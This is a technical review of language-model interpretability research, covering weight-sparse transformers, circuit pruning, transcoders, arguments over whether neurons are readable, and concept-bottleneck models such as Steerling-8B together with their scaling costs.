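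According to the superposition hypothesis, dense models are hard to read because they squeeze the computations of a much larger sparse network into too few units. Each unit then responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. A network with plenty of units and few connections should be less likely to combine unrelated things in one unit.

### Training with mostly zero weights

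The sparse models are small transformers, the standard design for language models, trained to predict Python code. Attention layers copy information from earlier tokens into the numbers, or channels, that represent the current token. Feed-forward (MLP) layers process each token separately, using units called neurons.

Gao and colleagues train the network as usual, but after every update they keep only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the next update adjusts all the weights before the largest are selected. The network starts dense, and they reduce the number of weights kept over the first half of training. They also allow only about a quarter of the units to be active for any given token.

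One part of the model stays dense, a table that scores every possible next token given the latest one. A person can read this table directly, and because of it the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow each other.

### How pruning finds a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model reads some Python code and chooses between two continuations. In one task, it chooses whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it chooses between ".add" and "+=" depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

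To find the circuit for a task, a pruning algorithm gives every node a switch. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to a channel. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data, so it no longer responds to the input. The algorithm sets the switches to minimise

task loss + c · (number of nodes left on)

where c is the price of keeping a node. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of 86% every time. The measure of readability is the number of edges, which are the nonzero weights connecting the remaining nodes.

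The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in three steps:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark. It gives each earlier token a weight proportional to exp(query × key), where the key comes from that neuron and the query is a constant.
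3. The head copies the second neuron's value from the opening mark to the current position, where a positive number favours a double mark.

Suppose there are 20 tokens, the key is 1 at the opening quotation mark and 0 elsewhere, and the query is 6. The opening mark then gets 95.5% of the head's attention. If the second neuron's value is +1 at the opening mark, the current position receives about +0.955, and the model closes the string with a double quotation mark.

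A second circuit let the team predict a mistake. The model determines whether to close one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, the same as one bracket among 20. A long nested list should therefore cause an error, and it did, even with nothing pruned. Long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar capability. Correctly predicting how a model will behave on new inputs is better evidence of understanding it than finding a small circuit.

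The circuits are harder to isolate than the diagrams suggest. The quotation circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The bracket circuit's main channels have 283 connections, and parts that the diagram leaves out have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without already knowing the task.

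They also tested whether each circuit was sufficient and necessary. Freezing everything outside the circuit preserved performance on the task, and removing its nodes from the full network severely harmed it. The full model might still solve the task differently, because pruning accepts any small set of nodes that gets the right answers, including one whose parts could work together only when everything around them is frozen. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicates the main results but presents evidence that the circuits do not match the model's "true computations". Gao and colleagues accept that full confidence would require a stricter test, such as causal scrubbing, which swaps in activity from other inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference.

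### What weight sparsity costs

For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Widening the network improves this trade-off. With the number of nonzero weights held constant, a wider model has a lower loss and smaller circuits. It has more possible positions for those weights and fewer of them per neuron. For example, 1,000 nonzero weights average ten per neuron in a network of 100 neurons, but two per neuron in a network of 500. Longer training also lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

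Sparse models have circuits about 16 times smaller than those of equally capable dense models, but they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing. One reason is that training still calculates an update for every weight, including the zeros. Another is that many neurons stop responding to any input.

Better software could reduce the penalty, but Gao and colleagues think it unlikely that sparse networks of this kind will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the team writes that having to train a new model is a downside, which they accept because the resulting circuits are so clean. The team hopes to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and use them to learn what to look for in larger dense models.

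Even that would be a large step, because Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, still lists this as a challenge.

### Can a person understand a single weight?

A circuit explains what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in another. In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined single weights without choosing a task first (*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*). They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

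To test a rule, they let the weight work only where the rule holds and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L_normal) / (L_without − L_normal)

Here L_rule is the loss when the weight works only where the rule holds, and L_without is the loss when it never works. Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If restoring the weight where the rule holds lowers the loss to 2.002, recovery is 0.8. A second check restores the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, which should recover very little. To pass, a rule needs a recovery of at least 0.75 on the first check and at most 0.25 on the second. It also can't apply to more than half of all positions, because a rule that always applies would be useless.

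| Model | Pass on the original text | Pass on new text | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python (OpenAI) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one keeps a dense output stage to limit the loss of performance, and its share of reliably readable weights is about six times that of the dense one. These shares count only nonzero weights, since zeros need no explanation. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short rule. A reliable rule also shows only when a weight matters, so a person would still have to work out what the weight does in those cases.

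### Fewer active neurons instead of fewer weights

Limiting how many neurons are active at once may reduce accuracy less than removing connections. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small models on children's stories and let only the K most active neurons in each MLP layer contribute. Their main model has 8,192 neurons per layer and uses 8 of them for each token.

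A language model described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons from the passages that activate it most, then used the description to predict which other passages activate it. Descriptions of the sparse model's neurons scored 0.866, where guessing would score 0.5. A dense model with the same loss scored 0.605, and one with the same width scored 0.667, so most of the gain came from sparsity rather than width. In 14 of 15 examples, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to preserve at least 95% of the original probability of the model's answer, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

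The sparse model needs eight times as many MLP neurons as the dense model it matches. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that the loss roughly follows

L = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons divided by the number of channels. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, which a layer 2.3 times as wide would offset. This is a much smaller penalty than the one for weight sparsity, but the formula comes from five-layer models and may not hold for large ones. The design also leaves each neuron's connections dense, so its circuits are small lists of neurons rather than wiring that a person can follow weight by weight.

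### Bridges to an existing model

A readable sparse model trained on Python code does not explain the dense model that a company already uses. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models alongside a dense one and connected them with a bridge before each attention or MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back.

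Training adds three losses to the usual one for predicting text:

- A translation loss measures the squared difference between the translated numbers and the real ones, in both directions.
- A dense-to-sparse loss starts a prediction in the dense model, crosses a bridge partway through, finishes in the sparse model, and compares the result with the dense model's own prediction.
- A sparse-to-dense loss does the same in the other direction.

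The last two use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p is the dense model's probability for each answer and q is the hybrid's. It is zero when the two models' probabilities are equal. If the dense model gives two answers 90% and 10% and the hybrid gives them 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.037. A model with eight such layers could mix sparse and dense parts in 256 ways, but training covers only those that switch once between sparse and dense.

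Gao and colleagues tested the bridges by changing one channel in a sparse model and transferring the change to a four-layer dense model. In one test, they gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then altered the channel that records the type of mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. In the other test, changing a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon had the expected effect, but it was weaker.

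These results show that a readable channel can correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the sparse model could replace the dense one or that the two compute their answers in the same way. A bridge could find the right direction in the dense model even if the two models reached it by different steps. To reduce computation, Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow set of important cases, such as deception or refusals.

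### Copying one layer at a time

Transcoders offer a cheaper way to imitate a dense model. Like the sparse autoencoders that RouterInterp uses, a transcoder describes a token with a long list of features, only a few of which are active. An autoencoder rebuilds a set of numbers from those same numbers. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP layer's output from its input:

ŷ = W_out · TopK(W_in x + b_in) + b_out

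where TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the others to zero. It can therefore take the layer's place, and its features lie on the computation path when it does.

Researchers normally can't check whether a transcoder has found the units a model uses, because nobody knows what those units are. Korznikov and colleagues could check, because exactly eight known neurons produce each output in their sparse model. They trained a transcoder and an autoencoder on one layer, giving both the correct number of units and the correct K. The transcoder's squared error was 1% of the size of the signal, compared with 3.8% for the autoencoder. The transcoder also matched the true neurons more closely. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights and the best match was 0.709, compared with 0.465 for the autoencoder (1 is a perfect match).

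A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the transcoder's units differed considerably from the real ones although it reproduced the layer's output almost perfectly. High fidelity did not guarantee faithfulness, even in a test that gave the method information it would not normally have.

### Replacing every layer

Small errors add up when copies replace a whole model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, measured this with a method that works directly on the weights. They approximate each dense matrix W as the product of two sparse ones:

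W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Fitting A and B takes far less text than training a transcoder. For one matrix of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, a few thousand tokens were enough to get close to the original model's loss, while the alternatives needed about a million. The method also worked on single matrices in Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger and newer model.

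Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small at once.

| Version | Text used (tokens) | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million | 3.90 | 49 |
| Sparse factors after further training | 20.6 million | 3.44 | 31 |
| Sparse model trained from scratch | 2,884 million | 3.45 | 32 |

Further training lowered the loss by 0.46, or about 0.01 per matrix, an error small enough that it would look harmless in a test of one matrix. The final version matched a sparse model trained from scratch but used less than 1% as much text, so the conversion seems to require much less training than Gao and colleagues' approach.

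But these models keep about 32% of their weights, whereas Gao and colleagues' sparsest models keep 0.1%, so a person would have far more connections to follow. Matching another sparse model is also an easier standard than matching the original GPT-2. The further training rewarded predicting text rather than copying GPT-2, so the repaired model may have become more accurate by departing from the model it was meant to explain. Yan and colleagues displayed six units from a circuit for comparing numbers, and four of them seemed to respond to numbers or quantities.

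### What an error term hides

Circuit tracing, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, uses transcoders to draw a diagram of how a model reached one answer. A model with transcoders in place of its MLP layers is called a replacement model. To make it reproduce the original's answer exactly, researchers can add back each copy's error:

y = ŷ + e

Here y is the layer's true output, ŷ is the transcoder's output and e is the error term. Suppose the original model gives the word "eat" a score of 5, with 3 coming from readable features and 2 from error terms. The totals match, but the diagram doesn't explain two fifths of the score. Error terms carry information that bypasses the readable features, so the exact match doesn't measure how good those features are. Researchers have to report the loss without the error terms to show how good the readable part is.

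Gao and colleagues point out that the original method also doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend to particular tokens. Later work also copies the attention layers. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) replaces GPT-2 with three kinds of transcoder: one for MLP layers, one for choosing where to attend, and one for the information that attention copies. This makes more of the model readable but creates more places where errors can enter.

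The diagram can also show the wrong steps. Circuit tracing uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute directly to several later layers. Suppose a model infers a state from a city in one layer, then the state's capital from the state in the next. A cross-layer transcoder could predict both from the city alone, so the diagram would show two direct links from the city and omit the link from state to capital. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates such a shortcut in a toy logical model with a known circuit. The copy gives the right answers, but someone relying on the diagram would wrongly expect the capital to stay the same after editing the "state" feature.

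### When the features are readable but the wiring isn't

Even a perfect list of features might not make a dense model's weights readable, because features have to share a limited number of channels and so overlap. For example, three features can fit into two channels if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A neuron that reads the first feature with a weight of 1 then also reads each of the other two with a weight of −0.5, even if they are irrelevant to what it computes.

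Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, use the term interference weights for connections between features that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them, and a person reading the weights would wrongly assume that one influences the other. The same researchers had earlier seen that many connections between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. Circuit tracing avoids the problem by analysing one prompt at a time, but the resulting diagram may not apply to the next prompt. Weight-sparse training avoids most interference weights from the start.

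### Are the neurons of dense models already readable?

All these methods assume that a dense model's neurons are too tangled to study, and early results supported this. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored neurons in a small model for interpretability, and the median score was 0 out of 14. OpenAI researchers counted only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable.

Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that this reading was wrong. Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and works at the interpretability company Goodfire, counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, another 7% had two related ones, and about 2% to 4% remained unexplained.

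Part of the argument concerns InceptionV1, the image network that first convinced many researchers that neurons were polysemantic. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, but the same size and data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity to neurons gradually coming to detect more. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only the first and last would think they were unrelated.

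The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the analysis includes. Cammarata presents it as a rough indication.

Other work supports the same conclusion without relying on that judgement. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features do, and traced circuits through the neurons directly. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire, 2026) studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in its experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Having a language model simulate a neuron from its written description repaired 73% of the restorable damage from removing the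 neuron, though only where the neuron was strongly active.

The descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is easy to rule out. Suppose a neuron is active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and its description is right 95% of the time for both active and inactive passages. Using the description would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active passages but also wrongly flag 495 inactive ones, so the neuron would be active in only 16% of the flagged passages.

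In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic fellowship project, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look at what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. They read its output with the J-lens, a technique for identifying the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds to both a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. The automated description of what activates this neuron doesn't mention John.

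In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This result is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that changing a fact usually meant changing many neurons, although most of those neurons represented related concepts.

### Replies to the case for readable neurons

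A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other dense families. Nobody could read 286,000 neurons to explain one token, even if each had a clear label. Goodfire kept 7.8% of the expert neurons in the model it tested, but that figure leaves out an expert that runs on every token. Including it raises the share to about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

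The results may also depend on the text used for testing. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that researchers most need explanations when a model does something unexpected. It suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, attempts to bypass safety training, and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. A description that works on ordinary text could fail on all of these.

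Korznikov and colleagues provide some evidence for superposition in neurons. When they distilled a sparse MLP layer into a dense one, each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This shows that a dense layer can store features this way, but the experiment forced it to imitate a sparse layer, and a dense layer that learns from text might store them differently. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. Linsefors expects it in the channels that carry information between layers, which need more compression, but not in the MLP neurons. This would explain why neurons could be readable when the weights between them are not.

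### What a redesign would still add

If most neurons in dense models are readable, a sparse redesign improves readability less than the published comparisons suggest. Korznikov and colleagues scored the dense models at 0.605 and 0.667 using short descriptions of what activates each neuron. Such descriptions would miss the role of the "John" neuron. A fairer comparison would apply the newer tools to both kinds of model.

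Studying a dense model's own neurons does not reduce its accuracy, because the model stays the same. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen by an AI agent or a simple similarity search could steer a model about as well as trained methods. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Retraining the whole model at 100 times the cost would be hard to justify for someone who wants to know what a particular neuron does.

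The advantage of weight sparsity is that it makes a model's connections easier to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim could reliably explain 15% of the nonzero weights in the sparse Python model but at most 1.5% in the dense models. The sparse model's circuit for quotation marks is also small enough to check edge by edge, though so far this kind of check is possible only for small models on simple tasks.

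## Does the cost of a concept layer grow with the language model?

Weight-sparse training changes every layer of a language model. Adding a concept layer is a smaller change, because it goes between the last layer of an ordinary network and the output. It makes only the final step readable. Concept bottlenecks for images often lost accuracy when their lists of concepts were incomplete. A language model may have to write about anything, so it needs a far longer list than an image model does.

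### CB-LLM

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, describe CB-LLM, a way to add a concept layer to a pretrained language model. The version that sorts texts into classes takes five steps to build:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, giving 208 to 476 concepts per dataset.
2. A small model scores how closely each concept matches each training text.
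3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative or if the concept comes from the list for a different class.
4. Training makes each unit of the concept layer reproduce the corrected scores for one concept.
5. A weighted sum of the units, with as few nonzero weights as possible, predicts the class.

| Model | Film reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
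| CB-LLM without the correction | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |
| CB-LLM with the correction | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| Ordinary RoBERTa model | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |

With the correction, CB-LLM is about as accurate as the ordinary model; without it, CB-LLM is 0.9 to 5.0 points less accurate. But the correction relies on the correct class label. Suppose a negative film review praises the acting. "Good acting" is on the list for positive reviews, so the correction marks this review as containing no good acting. The unit learns something closer to "good acting in a positive review", which predicts the class better but fits its name worse. In the human study, raters saw the texts that activated a unit most strongly, and those texts would not reveal the negative reviews where the unit wrongly stays off.

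A text-generating model must predict many words that no list of concepts covers, so the text-generating version of CB-LLM adds an unlabelled channel. Gao, Meng and colleagues explain that adversarial training removes information about the named concepts from this channel. This stops the channel from duplicating the concepts, but the channel can still carry any other information. Sun and colleagues report that this version also matches ordinary models. *Concept Layers* (2025), a paper on a rival design, objects that CB-LLMs are built for one task at a time and depend on another language model to supply the concepts.

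### How Steerling-8B splits a score

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a general-purpose language model from Guide Labs with a concept layer and about 8 billion parameters. Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they predict text from left to right, but Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens, starting with the whole block hidden and revealing the tokens in any order.

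Just before the output, the model represents each position in the text as a list of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state h. The concept layer writes h as a sum of three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, comes from 33,732 known concepts, which have names. Each has a direction (a fixed list of 4,096 numbers) and an activation between 0 and 1, and k is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its activation. The second part, u, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no names during training. The residual ε is what remains. The final model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each position.

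The model scores a possible token by multiplying h by that token's weights w and adding up the results. The score therefore splits exactly:

h·w = k·w + u·w + ε·w

Suppose h is (3, 1) and the weights for "racket" are (1, 2), which gives a score of 5. The known concept "tennis" has the direction (2, 0) and an activation of 0.9, so k is (1.8, 0) and adds 1.8 to the score. An unknown concept with the direction (1, 1) and an activation of 0.6 also adds 1.8. The residual is (0.6, 0.4), which adds the remaining 1.4.

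The split would be exact even if the concepts were meaningless. If "tennis" had a random direction, the residual would change to make up the difference, and the total would still be 5. Because the three parts always add up to h, removing the concept layer from the trained model would not change its output. Error terms make circuit-tracing diagrams exact in the same way. The split is useful only if the named concepts contribute a large share of the score and their names accurately describe what their activations represent.

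### A library of 33,732 concepts

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts broad enough, so they built one, called Atlas. A language model, Mistral-Small, wrote short tags for 44 million passages from web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. The team grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had Mistral-Small name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. They also added just over 100 labels for tone, demographic groups and topics relevant to AI alignment. A smaller model then learned to assign the concepts and labelled 11 billion passages for training.

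The labels became less reliable at this last step. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language model gave the original concept assignments an average score of 3.50 and the smaller model's assignments 2.94. A score of 3 means the concept is moderately present in the chunk, and 2 means the connection is weak. Human ratings on small samples were about 0.4 points higher.

The team also tested whether people could recognise the concepts. For each of 100 concepts, they listed the words with the highest lift:

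lift = P(word | concept) / P(word)

If "serve" makes up 0.5% of the words in chunks about tennis and 0.01% of all words, its lift is 50. Nine people saw only these words, suggested a name for them, and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. Of the ratings, 55% were recognisable, 27% borderline and 17% incoherent.

Eight people then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written each name. The Atlas names scored 3.98 out of 5 on average and the human names 3.50. Names taken from similar but different concepts scored 2.72 or less. Mistral-Small had an advantage because it had seen the tags in each cluster, while the people who wrote names saw only the word lists. The study supports the names in the library, but it did not test whether Steerling-8B activates "tennis" when a text is about tennis.

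### Four losses and the risk of leakage

Training minimises the sum of four losses:

- The language loss measures how well the model predicts hidden tokens.
- The concept loss compares the activations of known concepts with the Atlas labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to supply whatever is left of h after subtracting the correct known concepts, which shrinks the residual.
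- The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts.

An Atlas label applies to a whole chunk, so the concept loss combines the activations at several tokens, treating each as an independent probability that the concept is present. If "tennis" has activations of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 at three hidden tokens, the combined probability is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 64%.

The language loss can still cause leakage in the known concepts. To limit it, Madsen and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones before the output, always at the start of pretraining and half the time later on. In a trial with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they let the share of replaced concepts fall to zero during pretraining. Accuracy did not change, but the concepts became less readable, and the score for how well they matched the words they promote fell from about 3.7 to 2.6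 out of 5.

In Steerling-8B's second stage of training, on 150 billion tokens, the share did fall to zero. This prepared the model for ordinary use, where it has no correct labels to rely on, but it also removed a safeguard against leakage. The independence loss doesn't replace that safeguard, because it only reduces overlap between the known and unknown parts. In the team's example, a "sports" concept could still carry information about gender. The split would correctly show the effect of changing the concept's activation, but the concept's name wouldn't fully describe the information it carries.

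### What the scaling study measured

To find out whether the cost grows with scale, Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models with and without concept layers. For each of four computing budgets, they trained several model sizes, giving the smaller models more text, and estimated which size would have the lowest loss. They then fitted two power laws in the amount of computing C:

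lowest loss ∝ C^a
best model size ∝ C^b

A separate formula estimated the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and text. The ranges in the table are 90% intervals.

| Models | Loss exponent a | Size exponent b | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
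| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

The team concludes that a concept layer shifts the exponents by a "small, fixed" offset and that the loss it adds does not grow with scale. But a fixed difference between exponents means that the gap in loss changes with scale. According to these fits, ten times as much computing lowers the loss of autoregressive models by 12.9% without concepts and 14.9% with them, and the loss of diffusion models by 11.5% and 15.3%. The gap was therefore narrowing, and if the trends continued, the models with concepts would eventually have a lower loss than the ordinary ones.

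That is unlikely to happen, because part of the improvement comes from the study's design. Models of every size used the same library. The concept layer increased the smallest model from 9.2 million to 82.8 million parameters, but the largest only from 5.69 billion to 6.01 billion. The small models with concepts did poorly for their computing budgets, which makes the improvement with scale look steeper. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. It may also explain why the estimated irreducible loss is lower with concepts, although the intervals for the two kinds of model are wide and overlap.

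The comparison also covers a narrower range of computing than the three orders of magnitude the team claims for the study. The budgets listed for the small models span a factor of only 17 without concepts and 31 with them. Steerling-8B used 760 times as much computing as the largest budget for ordinary models, but the team did not train an ordinary counterpart for it. Doing so would have been expensive, since Steerling-8B's pretraining alone took 320 graphics processors about three weeks.

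Steerling-8B had no twin without concepts, so the team could only compare it with a forecast from smaller models with concepts. The forecast loss was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, so perplexity was about 12% higher than forecast. A simple power law had predicted a loss of 2.25. The 2.61 forecast is fairly accurate for such a long extrapolation, but it doesn't measure how well an ordinary model would have done.

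The concept layer's share of the parameters also depends on the size of its library. The layer makes up about 4% of the parameters at Steerling-8B's size, and with the same library it would make up under 1% in the largest models. But the team hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each known concept needs 8,192 weights at Steerling-8B's size, so a million of them would need 8.2 billion, about as many as the entire model has.

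### Does readability improve with scale?

Madsen and colleagues also tracked four measures of readability, and all four improved as compute increased in both kinds of model. The table compares Steerling-8B with the forecast based on smaller models.

| Measure | Better if | Forecast | Steerling-8B | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 1.55 | 2.86 |
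| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Match between concepts and words (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The concept loss is hard to interpret because almost all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one chunk. In a test, the labelling model assigned about eight labels per chunk. With eight labels per chunk, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would have a loss of only 0.0022. Guide Labs' release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text.

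The independence loss was better than this forecast, but a second forecast, with model size and the amount of text as separate factors, had predicted 0.62. The loss rose sharply in the last third of pretraining, when most of the model's input tokens were hidden and it relied more on its own concept predictions. The second stage of training lowered the loss, but instruction tuning, which teaches the model to follow requests, raised it to its highest reported value. Larger models were more readable by these measures, but longer training did not reliably improve readability.

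For the last measure, a language model scores how well the words that a concept promotes fit the concept's name. Steerling-8B scored 3.77, which is between a partial match and a good match with some unrelated words.

### Steerling-8B against other open models

These are the scores, in percent, of Steerling-8B and six open models of similar size before instruction tuning. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the other six used 2 to 16 times as much computing as Steerling-8B. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and PIQA test common sense, MMLU and ARC test knowledge and reasoning, and GSM8K and MATH test mathematics.

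| Test | Steerling-8B | LLaMA2 7B | DeepSeek 7B | LLaMA3 8B | Gemma 1 7B | LLaDA 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 70.3 | 76.0 | 75.4 | 79.1 | 81.2 | 70.5 | 83.8 |
| WinoGrande | 64.2 | 72.5 | 70.5 | 77.3 | 72.3 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| PIQA | 75.9 | 79.1 | 79.2 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 73.6 | 80.1 |
| MMLU | 46.4 | 45.9 | 48.2 | 65.4 | 64.3 | 65.9 | 63.7 |
| ARC | 52.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 53.1 | 53.2 | 45.9 | 79.8 |
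| GSM8K | 44.4 | 13.1 | 17.4 | 48.7 | 46.4 | 70.3 | 67.5 |
| MATH | 8.0 | 4.3 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 24.3 | 31.4 | 19.1 |
| Average | 51.6 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 61.8 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B's average is about 6 points below that of the other six models, and nearly 16 points below the best of them. It beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K. Without that test, it averages 52.9, against 54.0 for LLaMA2 and 54.6 for DeepSeek. Its GSM8K score rose from 14.0 to 44.4 in the second stage of training, which included far more mathematics. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6 on a different set of tests, against 45.4 for five similar models.

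These gaps don't show how much the concept layer affects accuracy, because Steerling-8B used less computing than the other models and was trained on different text. Its developers also made mistakes that had little to do with concepts. They hid too many tokens late in pretraining, which lowered the model's MMLU score by about a quarter from its best before the second stage repaired the damage. The benchmarks show that a model with a concept layer can be useful at this size, but not whether an ordinary model with the same training would have done better.

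### What "concept contribution" counts

Steerling-8B's concept contribution of 87.6% sounds as if named concepts explain most of each prediction. But the measure counts the unknown concepts too:

(|k·w| + |u·w|) / (|k·w| + |u·w| + |ε·w|)

In the "racket" example, the concept contribution is 3.6/5, or 72%, although "tennis" accounts for only 36%. The 87.6% average combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much the known ones contribute. The measure also ignores cancellation. If the known concepts add 4 to a score, the unknown ones subtract 3 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 88%, yet removing the residual would halve the score.

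The unknown concepts are closer to a side channel than an explanation, because they are trained to supply whatever the labels leave out. Some are recognisable. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) reports thousands of new concepts, including British spelling, typographic errors and the word "you" in six languages. But people can name such concepts only after training, and thousands would still be a small part of the 101,196 unknown concepts.

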